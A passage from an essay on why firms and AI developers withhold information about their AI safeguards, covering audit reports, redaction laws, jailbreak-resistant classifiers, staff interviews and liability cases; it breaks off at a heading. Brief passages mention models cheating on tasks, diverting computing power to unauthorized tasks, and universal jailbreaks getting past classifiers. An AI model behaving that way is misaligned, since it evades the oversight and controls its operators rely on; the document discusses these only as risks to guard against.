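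The format of annual reports partly explains why companies underreport safeguards. The law requires a company to warn investors, in a section on risk factors, of anything that could seriously hurt it. The company has much less reason to describe a safeguard, and it may face penalties if it exaggerates one.

If Larkfield were a listed company, its report might truthfully state that AI systems could expose it to fraud and errors, and that the board supervises an AI policy. Another wholesaler would learn nothing from this about Larkfield's approval rule, only that AI agents can be defrauded, which it probably knew already. The number of organizations with AI policies is therefore a poor measure of how much they share about their practices. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, notes that more organizations are adopting policies on responsible AI, but an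 organization can have a policy without any tested safeguards.

Annual reports are also a poor place to look for operating details, because they are written for investors. A deploying firm that leaves these details out may still share them elsewhere, and firms often disclose much more to their customers.

### What only customers see

Before buying software, a large company usually sends the seller a security questionnaire. It can have hundreds of questions, such as who may change the system's settings, how the seller tests for weaknesses and how quickly it reports a breach. The buyer often also asks for an audit report. The most common in the United States is a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines the seller's controls against a set of professional criteria.

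The Type 2 version of this report covers several months and describes each control the auditor tested, the test, and any failures. Sellers normally show it only to customers and prospective customers who have agreed to keep it confidential. For its website, a seller can order a SOC 3 report, which gives the auditor's conclusion but leaves out the detailed tests and their results. If the seller of Larkfield's agent commissioned both, the public would learn that the auditor was satisfied, but only Larkfield and others with access to the Type 2 report could read that the auditor tested 25 changes to access rights and found that two had no approval.

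Private disclosure of this kind removes most of the reasons a firm has to stay silent in public. Rivals and attackers don't see the report unless somebody leaks it. Customers are also willing to pay for quality, so unraveling may work quite well in private. A company can therefore convince its customers that its safeguards are good without publishing anything about them.

The same arrangement stops the knowledge from spreading. If Larkfield finds a clever safeguard in the seller's report, its confidentiality agreement prevents it from telling other wholesalers, so each buyer has to ask the same questions again. Sellers may prefer this. One company declined to take part in the transparency index because it thought such transparency was inappropriate for companies that serve businesses. But the three highest scorers on the index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, so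 private disclosure to customers doesn't have to replace public disclosure.

Customers may not learn whether AI safeguards work, either. The criteria for SOC 2 reports cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy in any kind of computer service. An auditor can confirm that only authorized staff may change an agent's instructions without testing whether a false invoice can trick the agent. The customer would then have good evidence about the seller's ordinary computer security, but possibly none about the safeguard that matters most to them.

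### How much secrecy attackers justify

Charnock and colleagues treat monitors and classifiers as more sensitive than general training because an attacker who knows exactly how a safeguard works may find a way around it. They add that details of how a developer tests its classifiers or protects its models from theft could also expose weaknesses. They note that each developer currently decides for itself which details are too dangerous to publish.

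How much secrecy this reason justifies depends on what an attacker would gain from each detail. A thief gains almost nothing from learning that Larkfield has some safeguard against false invoices, since any sensible wholesaler would. He gains a lot from learning that the clerks ring the number printed on the invoice, but much less from learning that they ring the number in last year's contract, because he can't change that number. Secrecy therefore helps most when a safeguard would fail if outsiders understood it, and those safeguards also most need outside criticism.

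Test results fall between these cases. If Larkfield announces that it stops 92 percent of false invoices, a thief can work out that he should expect about one success in 13 attempts. If another wholesaler announces 60 percent, he will try that one first. So publishing a result may protect a firm with a strong safeguard and endanger a firm with a weak one. Fear of attackers could explain why weaker firms withhold results, but it is a poor reason for the best firms to withhold theirs.

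As a rough check on the argument, the audits suggest that security is not the main reason for developers' silence, since most seem to withhold material about their safeguards and tests whether or not it is sensitive. Only three of the 13 companies in the transparency index published results for safeguards added in post-training, though many of these are training methods of the kind that Charnock and colleagues consider generally safe to describe. No company released the code and prompts for repeating its safeguard tests, which could help an attacker. But only two released them for their capability tests, where this danger is much smaller.

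Some safeguards are meant to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model outside the developer's control. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of their 16 companies had published nothing by the end of 2024 that earned a point for protecting weights. They accept that disclosing these measures in full could make them less effective. In the transparency index a year later, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their measures. The figures are not directly comparable, because the two studies scored different sets of companies and some of those in the earlier study hardly develop models at all.

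Wan and colleagues report, however, that the index led some companies to disclose these measures for the first time. Researchers had asked a precise question and published the score, while the danger from attackers had not fallen. Wan and colleagues judge that a company can answer in the detail they require with little or no loss of security. Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for not disclosing information on other indicators, both gave enough detail to earn the point.

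Security is a reason to keep thresholds, prompts, detection rules and unrepaired weaknesses secret. It is a weak reason to withhold which safeguards exist or what risks they address, and only a partial reason to withhold results. A developer worried about publishing an exact figure could publish a range, or wait to publish the figure until it has replaced the version it tested.

Charnock and colleagues propose sending the sensitive details to regulators and trusted assessors through secure channels, which would answer the security objection. But as they acknowledge, a developer may also withhold test results because they are embarrassing, and a regulator may be as unimpressed by them as the public would be.

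### What the law lets a developer cut

New laws require companies to publish some information about their safeguards but allow redactions. California's SB 53 lets large developers redact their published safety frameworks where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

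New York's RAISE Act, a similar law on the most capable models, also permits redactions for reasons including trade secrets and public safety. Both laws require developers to send the state regular, confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish redacted versions, which would take little extra work because the summaries already exist.

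Developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to give regulators full reports on their models and safety frameworks. The developers need to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks. They may leave out anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code also encourages them to consider releasing more. Wan and colleagues note that the AI Act itself requires little public disclosure from model developers beyond a summary of their training data.

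Trade secrecy is the most contentious of these exemptions. California law defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because others don't know it, and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Critics argue that this definition is far too broad for safety information. Larkfield's habit of checking last year's contract could qualify if staff had promised not to discuss it. A record of failed safeguards could also qualify, since a rival could use it to avoid the same mistakes.

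Under this definition, the more a safeguard would help other firms, the more economic value it has as a secret, and the stronger its owner's case for redacting it. A trade secret exemption therefore makes it easiest to withhold the disclosures that other firms would find most useful. A cybersecurity exemption is easier to limit because the developer has to explain how an attacker could use the information.

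There is a case for some secrecy, because a developer that had to hand each new safeguard to its rivals would have less reason to pay for inventing one. But this mainly justifies secrecy about how a safeguard works, since a rival can't copy a safeguard from its failure rate. A narrower rule could protect the method and still require developers to report how well it works, much as drug makers may keep a manufacturing process secret while reporting their trial results.

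SB 53 allows only necessary redactions and requires developers to keep the full text, which the state could inspect later. How well these rules work will depend on whether officials challenge weak justifications for redacting. The rules also apply only to disclosures the law requires, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to report how often their safeguards fail.

### Safeguards published with their results

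Some developers have published specific safeguards with evidence of how well they work. The clearest example is *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), in which Anthropic researchers described classifiers that screen both requests to a model and its answers. The researchers listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content, used a model to generate many examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. They then invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get the model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 hours of attacks on an early version, nobody found one that got answers to most of the questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

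The early version refused too many harmless requests, so the researchers built another. In automated tests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86 percent without the classifiers to 4.4 percent with them. The paper also reported that the classifiers raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing power needed to run the model by about 24 percent. Another developer could use these figures to decide whether to build such a safeguard. They measure performance against particular attacks rather than harm prevented, but they are much more informative than a claim that the safeguard is in use.

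The security argument is strongest for classifiers, yet in this example Anthropic disclosed its classifier's general design, tests and drawbacks without giving attackers the working classifier to study. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, according to Charnock and colleagues. The testers found universal jailbreaks and ways to get coded requests past the classifiers. The companies used these findings, which publication alone could not have produced, to strengthen their safeguards.

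Developers have also described working procedures. OpenAI has explained how it monitors the coding agents its staff use for misbehaviour. Anthropic has disclosed that it spent 24 hours testing its Claude Mythos Preview model for misaligned behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Rivals could copy either practice from the published description, but they couldn't tell from the description alone whether 24 hours was long enough to find anything.

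These published cases do not represent the safeguards that stay private well. Companies choose what to publish, and a paper reporting a fall from 86 to 4.4 percent is easier to approve than one reporting a fall from 86 to 70 percent. The cases also come from a few of the largest developers, which employ researchers who want to publish. A wholesaler has no such researchers, and its clerks gain nothing by writing up their phone calls.

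Companies that disclose their safeguards can still be criticized for them, though apparently less than companies with nothing to disclose. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers described Anthropic's classifiers and measures from three other companies as constructive attempts to prevent the most extreme risks, but judged these attempts "entirely inadequate". Anthropic still shared the highest grade in that area, a D+, while six companies received an F.

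### What a gap in the documents can mean

In the White House study, a score of zero meant that the researchers had not found sufficient evidence. Wang and colleagues point out that the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so a company could keep the other seven and still score zero on them. Readers could easily mistake that score for a measure of what the company did, when it would only reflect what the company published.

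Researchers also miss things that companies have published. For the six companies that didn't submit reports to the transparency index, Wan and colleagues searched for information both by hand and with an AI agent. The agent found additional information on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the researchers found information it had missed on 8. They combined the two sets of findings but probably still missed some information. After all 13 companies saw their draft scores, they clarified or corrected their answers on an average of 19 indicators, and the average score rose by almost 10 points.

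Concern about rivals or attackers does not easily explain that increase, because they were as much of a threat after the researchers' email as before it. Some gaps apparently exist because nobody at the company was assigned to fill them. This lack of assigned responsibility also helps explain why companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, although companies with more to show may be more willing to take part.

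A good score can also mislead. In the White House study, 14 of the 16 companies received the full score for marking images and sound as AI-generated, but many of them made no models that produce either. Even a detailed disclosure may be wrong, because outsiders usually can't inspect the systems it describes. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since a false statement stays on record, but they accept that a developer could understate its risks if nobody can check.

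An audit of Larkfield's public documents would give it a zero for the approval rule whether the finance director had an unpublished comparison between branches, nobody had ever made one, or no clerk had ever picked up the telephone.

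## What people inside companies say about holding back

Published documents show what firms leave out but seldom explain why, so several researchers have asked people who handle safety and security information at work. Engineers who build AI products mostly say that disclosure would help rivals, while security specialists who exchange warnings about attackers mostly cite legal risk and rules against sharing. Few of these people decide what their company publishes, so they are often explaining someone else's decision.

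### Crash data as private property

The most detailed interviews come from companies that develop self-driving cars. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve people from twelve organizations in 2023, for 50 to 90 minutes each, about why these companies rarely share their records of crashes and near-crashes. Half of the interviewees worked for established carmakers or their suppliers, and the rest mainly for specialist firms. Most were engineers or researchers. The researchers found them through professional contacts because companies guard their intellectual property too closely for open recruitment to work well.

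All twelve saw the benefits of sharing. One complained that test cars from many companies drive around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data over and over. The twelve also thought companies could overcome the obstacles people usually cite. Most companies already blur the faces of passers-by, for example, and the researchers suggest that privacy may sometimes be an excuse.

The interviewees worried more about what a rival could learn from the data. A company has to decide which events count as dangerous, how to find them among millions of ordinary ones and how to label them. One interviewee's team searches for images of a person lying on the ground, because a cyclist or motorcyclist often ends up there after a serious collision. A rival that received the labelled images would also learn what to search for. The records could also reveal how a company builds its models, which prototypes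 it is testing and where its system fails. Some records would raise liability questions, since many rare events involve drivers doing something illegal, such as using a phone.

These answers make it harder to separate incident reporting from practice sharing, because the interviewees wanted to withhold incident records largely to protect their methods. If Larkfield published a log of suspicious invoices with a column headed "number matches last year's contract", an attentive reader would learn its clerks' most effective check.

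The interviewees accepted that road safety is a public good, but they regarded the knowledge in their data as private property. One called data "the new gold" because the first company to find a solution is the first to reach the market. Companies had also paid heavily for this knowledge, including one that had brought its labelling in-house and employed 600 to 700 people to do it.

It is hard to tell how much the data would help a rival. None of the twelve reported using outside crash data to design vehicles, so they had little basis for comparing their own records with anyone else's. Many believed their company led the field in some part of the work. Some may be right, but a company that never sees its rivals' data can easily overestimate the value of its own.

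Sandhaus and colleagues also describe data sharing as political even within a company. This would matter a lot if true, since a safeguard that never reaches another department is unlikely to reach another firm. But the published interviews contain little about it. They include no account of a dispute between two teams, and because the researchers interviewed only one person per company, they could not have heard both sides of one.

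The interviewees were more willing to share when they could protect their methods. One company was working on federated learning, in which each firm trains a common model on its own data and shares only the improved model. Several people preferred sharing with universities because it would improve their company's reputation without directly helping a competitor.

### What staff at AI developers report

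*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay, looks for similar behaviour at AI developers. Its writer, then in a training programme for AI safety researchers, collected public statements and questioned current and former staff. The writer is confident that the leading developers keep some safety research internal, but much less confident about why.

The essay uses the term "safety hoarding" for withholding important safety research for commercial gain, and most of the motives it proposes involve competition. A developer may want business customers to see it as the only safe choice. A method that stops a model from cheating on its tasks also makes the model more useful, so rivals that copied it would get a better product as well as a safer one. A developer that expects regulation might also withhold a technique until the law requires something like it, then win customers while its rivals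 catch up.

Another motive for holding back is to avoid criticism. A developer that publishes an effective but expensive safeguard may have to explain why it doesn't use it. This doesn't always prevent publication, since Anthropic reported how much extra computing its classifiers required along with their results. But Anthropic had built a version it considered practical, and a developer whose best safeguard doubled its costs might be less willing to publish.

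In the published discussion of the essay, one reader doubted that the commercial motive applies to every kind of safeguard. Business customers will pay to avoid failures that hurt them, but they have little reason to pay one supplier more for reducing the risk of a global catastrophe, because they face that risk whichever supplier they choose. If so, developers gain more by hiding safeguards against everyday failures than by hiding those against catastrophes. The writer replied that the two kinds of safeguard are hard to separate. For example, a safeguard that stops a model from diverting computing power to unauthorized tasks saves the customer money and may also prevent a catastrophe.

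Accounts from OpenAI differ on how much safety work the company publishes, but they may describe different kinds of work. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of it is unpublished and that the company should release more. He said that the safety work he saw focused on practical risks such as hate speech and attempts to manipulate a model. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of the company's research on extreme risks is published. Steven Adler, another former employee, had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to extreme risks. Gao had not, but accepted that colleagues might have a different experience.

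A former policy researcher at OpenAI told the writer that getting approval to publish had become harder over the years, especially for a paper that described a problem without a solution. A paper about a working safeguard offers a solution, which should help it get approved, but to be convincing it also has to show how badly the model behaves without the safeguard and how often the model still fails with it.

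Two Anthropic researchers gave more favourable accounts of their employer. In late 2023, one said the company's policy was to publish safety research even if doing so hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. The other said more recently that researchers were "generally very free to publish things" but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Two people chosen by one writer can't speak for a whole company, but their accounts are consistent with Anthropic's relatively good record in the audits.

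### DeepMind's publication rules

The clearest evidence of a deliberate policy concerns Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the changes were meant to protect the company's lead in AI. Researchers now had to convince several colleagues before publishing, and some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI had to wait six months.

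Nolan (2026) recounts in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that DeepMind's publication rules made it particularly difficult to publish work that revealed commercially valuable techniques or exposed weaknesses in products. A good paper on a safeguard may well do both. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

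The reported rules cover generative AI research in general, so they don't show how many safety papers DeepMind delayed or stopped. A six-month wait is also much less harmful than permanent secrecy, but it can last for much of the time that a safeguard for a particular model is useful to anyone else.

Secrecy may also make it harder for a company to attract and keep staff. In mid-2023, DeepMind was hiring about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring only about two, according to figures Nolan reports from Zeki Data, a firm that tracks technical workers. Zeki's researchers suggest that the publication rules weakened DeepMind's appeal. However, the current and former employees Nolan interviewed also pointed to large cash offers from rivals, low morale and the attraction of shares in companies about to go public, and the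 figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25 percent went to Anthropic and 14 percent to OpenAI. They presumably took a good deal of knowledge with them. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes a former OpenAI employee who said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". Publication rules may therefore keep less knowledge from the largest rivals than from universities, regulators and small firms, which hire few of these people.

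### Work that nobody writes up

*On closed-door AI safety research* says ordinary reasons probably account for most of the safety research that developers leave unpublished today. A good paper takes a lot of effort, particularly at a company that sets a high standard to protect its reputation. Staff are under pressure to apply their findings to the next model before explaining them to outsiders. Some useful work is careful engineering based on published methods, and the people who do it may not think it is worth a paper.

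Suppose a team at a developer improves a monitor so that it misses 8 percent of an agent's harmful actions instead of 10. Writing this up properly would take two people a month. Meanwhile, a new model arrives that fails in different ways, and the team's manager asks them to work on that instead. Nobody has decided to keep the improvement secret, but if the team makes ten such improvements in a year, another developer could save a lot of work by reading about them.

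The audits also suggested that some gaps exist because filling them is nobody's job. If lack of time is the main reason for silence, it should work like the fixed cost in Verrecchia's model, and the unpublished research should be mostly small improvements. The essay predicts something like this, but no outsider has been able to check.

Some reasons for withholding research also concern safety. Besides the danger from attackers, there is the risk that research meant to make models safer could also make them more capable, or that preliminary results could cause a false alarm. A less familiar worry is that future models trained on papers about AI misbehavior will become more likely to misbehave in the same ways. *On closed-door AI safety research* accepts that such concerns can sometimes justify secrecy, but notes that a developer may also withhold a dual-use method to keep its commercial benefit.

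"We had no time" isn't a wholly innocent explanation either, because a company finds time for the work it rewards, and it may reward product launches far more than papers. But lack of time is much simpler to remedy than competition. The essay proposes that developers publish short research notes, which could be less polished and less certain than papers. This would require no change in the law, and it would suit the team with the slightly better monitor.

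### What employees are allowed to say

Confidentiality agreements may prevent employees from saying that a safeguard should be public. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining of "broad confidentiality agreements". According to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024), they wrote that these agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because they focus on illegal acts, and the law did not yet regulate many of the risks. Some signed anonymously, and some said they feared retaliation.

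The letter's signatories also wrote that AI companies hold substantial private information about "the adequacy of their protective measures", and have only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Until such a channel existed, they wanted staff to remain free to go public. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and other ways to raise concerns, and that confidentiality was important because unauthorized disclosures could help malicious actors.

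California has since passed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It prohibits developers of the most capable models from using contracts to stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers or violations of the law to the authorities. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. This addresses part of the letter, but it protects only warnings. An employee who believes that the company's monitor is excellent and that other developers should copy it has no comparable right to tell them.

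Confidentiality agreements also limit what researchers can learn from interviews. An employee may feel able to say that the company has become stricter about publishing, but not to describe the papers it blocked, so outsiders hear about the policy but can't judge whether the withheld work was important.

### Why security specialists hold back

Computer security is a useful comparison because firms in that field already share information with competitors. Specialists in cyber threat intelligence study attackers and warn each other about them. They often share threat indicators, which are technical traces of an attack, such as a malicious web address or file signature.

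For *Sharing, Compared*, Chi (2024) surveyed 90 people in this field in late 2023. About four in ten worked for security companies and as many for in-house teams at other businesses. Half were in North America. Legal liability and confidentiality topped the obstacles they faced, along with restrictions on sharing. Each had risen two places since a similar survey in 2022, according to *Sharing, Compared Part 3*, a summary by Pulsedive, the threat intelligence company that supported the research. Lack of time was also among the top three. Competitive advantage ranked lower, and fear of retaliation by attackers came last.

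One respondent said that their organization saw contact with outside specialists only as "a massive liability" and didn't want to understand its benefits. Others mentioned nondisclosure agreements and labels that limit how widely a recipient may share information. Such limits often protect another organization's secrets. If a bank warns Larkfield in confidence about a thief, Larkfield can't warn other wholesalers, even if it has no secrets of its own.

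Despite these obstacles, Chi's respondents did share their findings, mostly in private. About 80 percent shared them with small groups of trusted peers, and nearly as many with individuals they knew. Only a third used social media or public forums. If the survey had covered only public disclosure, the respondents would have seemed much more secretive than they were.

In a larger Swiss study, *To share or not to share*, Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues (2019) analyzed answers from 262 individual members of an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), through which firms in one sector exchange security information. They measured how often and how intensively each member shared, then looked for links with the member's attitude to sharing, trust in the information others provided, hope of a better reputation and expectation of something in return. They also asked about the effort involved,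 such as following elaborate rules for labelling and storing information. They found significant associations between these factors and sharing.

The study suggests that a firm's interests are only part of the explanation, because the person who would have to write the message also needs a reason to do it. Larkfield, for instance, might benefit from joining an exchange with other wholesalers and still contribute nothing because the clerk who knows about the telephone calls gets no time or credit for describing them.

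Mermoud and colleagues did not include fear of rivals or of lawsuits among their main factors, so their results can't show whether either fear discourages sharing more than the effort involved does. *Incentives for Human Agents to Share Security Information*, an earlier paper based on the same survey, included institutional barriers, but that term covers many possible reasons for not sharing.

Researchers know little about what hinders threat intelligence sharing, even though the field is relatively well studied. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) surveyed 18 practitioners in five organizations about their problems producing and sharing threat intelligence, because earlier literature did not record where those problems were concentrated. There seems to be no comparable survey of why firms that deploy AI do not share their safeguards.

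### Which reason insiders name most

People who build AI systems cite competition more often than the other three reasons. It is the main reason given in the interviews with self-driving car companies and the reports about DeepMind. Fear of bad publicity comes next, mainly in accounts from AI developers. In Chi's survey, however, legal liability and confidentiality come first.

The difference probably reflects the commercial value of the information. A malicious web address gives its owner little advantage over a competitor, so legal worries may be the main remaining obstacle to sharing it. A labelled set of crash records, however, may have taken years to build. An effective AI safeguard is usually more like the crash records, which suggests that with legal protection alone, companies would share fewer safeguards than threat indicators. This is less certain for firms that deploy AI. Larkfield's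 customers choose it for its kitchen equipment, so its managers may care less than a developer would about protecting a lead in AI safeguards.

These studies all share a similar bias in who took part. Sandhaus and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees may be unusually willing to discuss private practices. Chi describes the survey's results as directional and not statistically significant, and its respondents already exchanged information with peers. Mermoud and colleagues studied people who had joined a body created for sharing. The most secretive firms are largely missing from this research, and they may have different reasons for staying silent.

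The answers may also be convenient. Someone who says "Legal won't let us" can end the conversation and blame someone absent without giving any evidence. The speaker may never have seen the legal advice, and perhaps nobody asked for any. "Our rivals would copy it" implies that the work is worth copying. If a researcher visited Larkfield, the clerk might say that nobody had asked about the telephone calls, the IT manager that there was no time to write anything up, and the finance director that the lawyer had objected. All three could be telling the truth, but only the finance director could have released the figures.

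Records of actual decisions would be better evidence. A developer could let an assessor read the papers its reviewers rejected and the reasons they gave at the time. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests a simpler test, in which outsiders would compare how many safety papers and other papers each developer publishes over time. Researchers can check the legal explanation by questioning the people who give the advice, as some have done with the lawyers and investigators firms hire after a security breach.

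## Lawsuits and legal advice as reasons for silence

Security specialists in Chi's survey named legal liability as one of the main obstacles to sharing, and the fear has some basis. In US courts, a firm's description of its own safeguard can be used as evidence against the firm. The risk is greatest for firms that overstate a safeguard or record a weakness without fixing it, and much smaller for firms whose safeguards work as described. Lawyers often respond by advising firms not to write down what they have learned, which can keep the knowledge even from the firms' own engineers.

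### Raising the standard of care

A firm is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and somebody suffers as a result. The standard of care is the level of care a court expects. Suppose a thief poses as one of Larkfield's suppliers, and the AI agent sends him money that Larkfield owes the supplier. If the two firms go to court over who should bear the loss, the judge may ask whether Larkfield was careless. Larkfield would probably answer that it did what other wholesalers do.

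In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected the defense that most of the industry didn't use a safeguard either. Two tugs had each lost a coal barge in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, and the court concluded that prudent masters who heard them would have taken shelter. The tugs' masters missed the forecasts because their personal radios weren't working. The owner had supplied no radios, and only one company on the coast equipped its tugs with them. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs liable, writing that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

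Hand later turned the idea into a formula in the 1947 case *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Under the formula, leaving out a precaution is careless if its cost is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. In the invented comparison between Larkfield's branches, the approval rule prevented five thefts per 10,000 payments. If the average theft costs $48,000, the rule saves $24 per payment. Clerks telephone only for new accounts, so the calls might cost an average of 50 cents per payment. Once these figures were public, a wholesaler that made no calls would struggle to defend itself.

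Publication would therefore create a legal problem mainly for other wholesalers. The 1932 ruling did not hurt the company that had bought radios. The standard of care gives the leading firm little reason to keep quiet, although a firm with weak safeguards has good reason to hope that nobody publishes better ones.

Larkfield would be exposed to lawsuits if it used its rule at some branches and not others, as it did while comparing them. If a branch still waiting for the rule pays a thief in May, the supplier's lawyer can point out that Larkfield already had a remedy and was using it at other branches. Larkfield could reply that it didn't yet know whether the rule worked, but that reply weakens as the results come in. A proper comparison gives a firm the best evidence that its safeguard works, but it also creates a record of where the firm left people unprotected.

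### Taking on a duty

A firm can also take on a legal duty by starting a safeguard that other people come to rely on. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a tug ran aground after the light in a Coast Guard lighthouse failed. The US Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard did not have to run the lighthouse, but once it did and led sailors to depend on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working or warn them that it was out.

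No law requires Larkfield to call its suppliers. If it tells them that a clerk always calls before paying a new account, some of them may relax their own checks. If Larkfield then drops the calls during a busy month, a supplier can argue that it relied on the calls. The legal duty comes from the practice and the reliance, so silence doesn't remove it entirely, but a published description makes the reliance much easier to prove.

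Larkfield makes no promise to suppliers by explaining the rule to other wholesalers in a trade journal, especially if it dates the article and adds that its procedures may change. A firm that fears creating a duty has more reason to be careful about what it tells its customers than to refuse to tell its peers.

Voluntary standards may have a similar effect. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that such standards already carry legal force in the United States, because courts ask what a reasonable firm would do and can look to the standards for an answer. Their example is the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from a US government standards agency. If they are right, developers that write down good practice together help set the standard by which courts will judge them. The argument rests on general negligence law and old cases such as the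 one about the tugs, not on a ruling against an AI developer.

### Promises that turn out to be false

The case security staff cite most often as a warning is the one against SolarWinds, an American software company. In 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to its network-management program, which thousands of organizations had installed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023.

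Much of the case depended on a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website that described the company's safeguards. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's claims but let those based on the statement go ahead. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC's Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds* explains that he found the SEC had adequately alleged that the statement misleadingly presented the company's access controls and password policy as strong. Internal messages and presentations suggested otherwise. At that stage of a lawsuit a judge assumes that the allegations are true, so he did not find that SolarWinds had deceived anybody.

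No such finding ever came. The two sides told the court in July 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025). On November 20, the SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) announced that the agency was dropping the case permanently "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. McGuireWoods notes that the agreement to dismiss gives no reason for the change. SolarWinds and Brown won, but only after two years as defendants, and lawyers can still cite the 2024 ruling.

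The judge dismissed claims based on the company's general remarks in blogs and podcasts, which he called "corporate puffery", meaning talk too vague for an investor to rely on. This may discourage disclosure more than anything else in the case. Morrison Foerster advises companies to keep detailed public statements accurate and current. The advice is sensible, but a busy legal department can also follow it by removing details from the company's statements.

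At Larkfield, nobody could ever prove the sentence "We take payment security very seriously" false. "A clerk telephones the supplier before every payment to a new account" is far more useful to another wholesaler, but it becomes false the first time a clerk skips a call. Economic models predicted vagueness about claims that nobody can check, and the SolarWinds ruling adds a legal reason to be vague about claims that somebody can check.

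Reporting the result of a dated test carries less legal risk than promising that a safeguard will keep working. If a company says "In a test in March, our clerks stopped 184 of 200 false invoices," the statement stays true even if the clerks become careless in April, as long as the company doesn't imply that nothing has changed. The same applies when a developer reports how a particular version of a classifier performed against particular attacks.

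Regulators have also acted against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, brought a case against Evolv Technologies, which sells AI-based security scanners to schools and stadiums. The agency alleged that Evolv had overstated how well its scanners distinguished weapons from harmless objects. The settlement bars Evolv from making such claims without evidence and allowed some schools to cancel their contracts. In the same year DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 over the agency's allegation that it had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer" without ever testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer.

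In both cases the agency objected to claims that went beyond the evidence. An honest firm with test results has little to fear from this kind of enforcement, and may even benefit if it deters rivals from making empty claims. A firm that uses a safeguard it has never tested should be more careful about what it claims.

### Showing that the firm knew

Plaintiffs can use a firm's description of a safeguard's limits to argue that it knew about a danger. The most prominent examples in AI are lawsuits against OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with the chatbot, sued the company in California. On the same day, OpenAI published a post explaining that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could weaken as a conversation grew longer.

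OpenAI's statement was useful to other developers because it meant that testing safeguards only in short conversations could miss serious failures. Seven more suits followed in November 2025, and plaintiffs have also cited the statement as evidence that the company knew its safeguards could fail in the kind of conversation that did the harm. OpenAI had also written that it learned this over time, which raises the question of when it first knew.

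OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death in its formal answer that November, arguing among other things that he had misused the product. At the end of 2025 the cases were still at an early stage, with no verdict on liability, so they show how plaintiffs use such a statement but not how much it costs a company. The families also had other evidence, including the conversations themselves, and would have sued without the statement.

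The statement came after the death, so it is only indirect evidence of what OpenAI knew before. It would be stronger evidence in a suit over later harm, because the company could no longer claim ignorance. By then, however, the company would have had time to fix the weakness, so disclosing a weakness is legally most dangerous for a firm that then does nothing about it.

Silence also offers less protection than it appears to. In the SolarWinds case, the SEC relied on internal presentations the company never meant to publish. Before a US trial, each side can usually demand the other's relevant documents through a process called discovery. If Larkfield's finance director has a report showing that the clerks missed 16 of 200 false invoices, a supplier's lawyer may obtain it whether or not she has published it. Publishing the report makes it easier to find, which makes a lawsuit more likely, but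 only a firm with no record can be sure that none will be read in court.

### What Rule 407 protects

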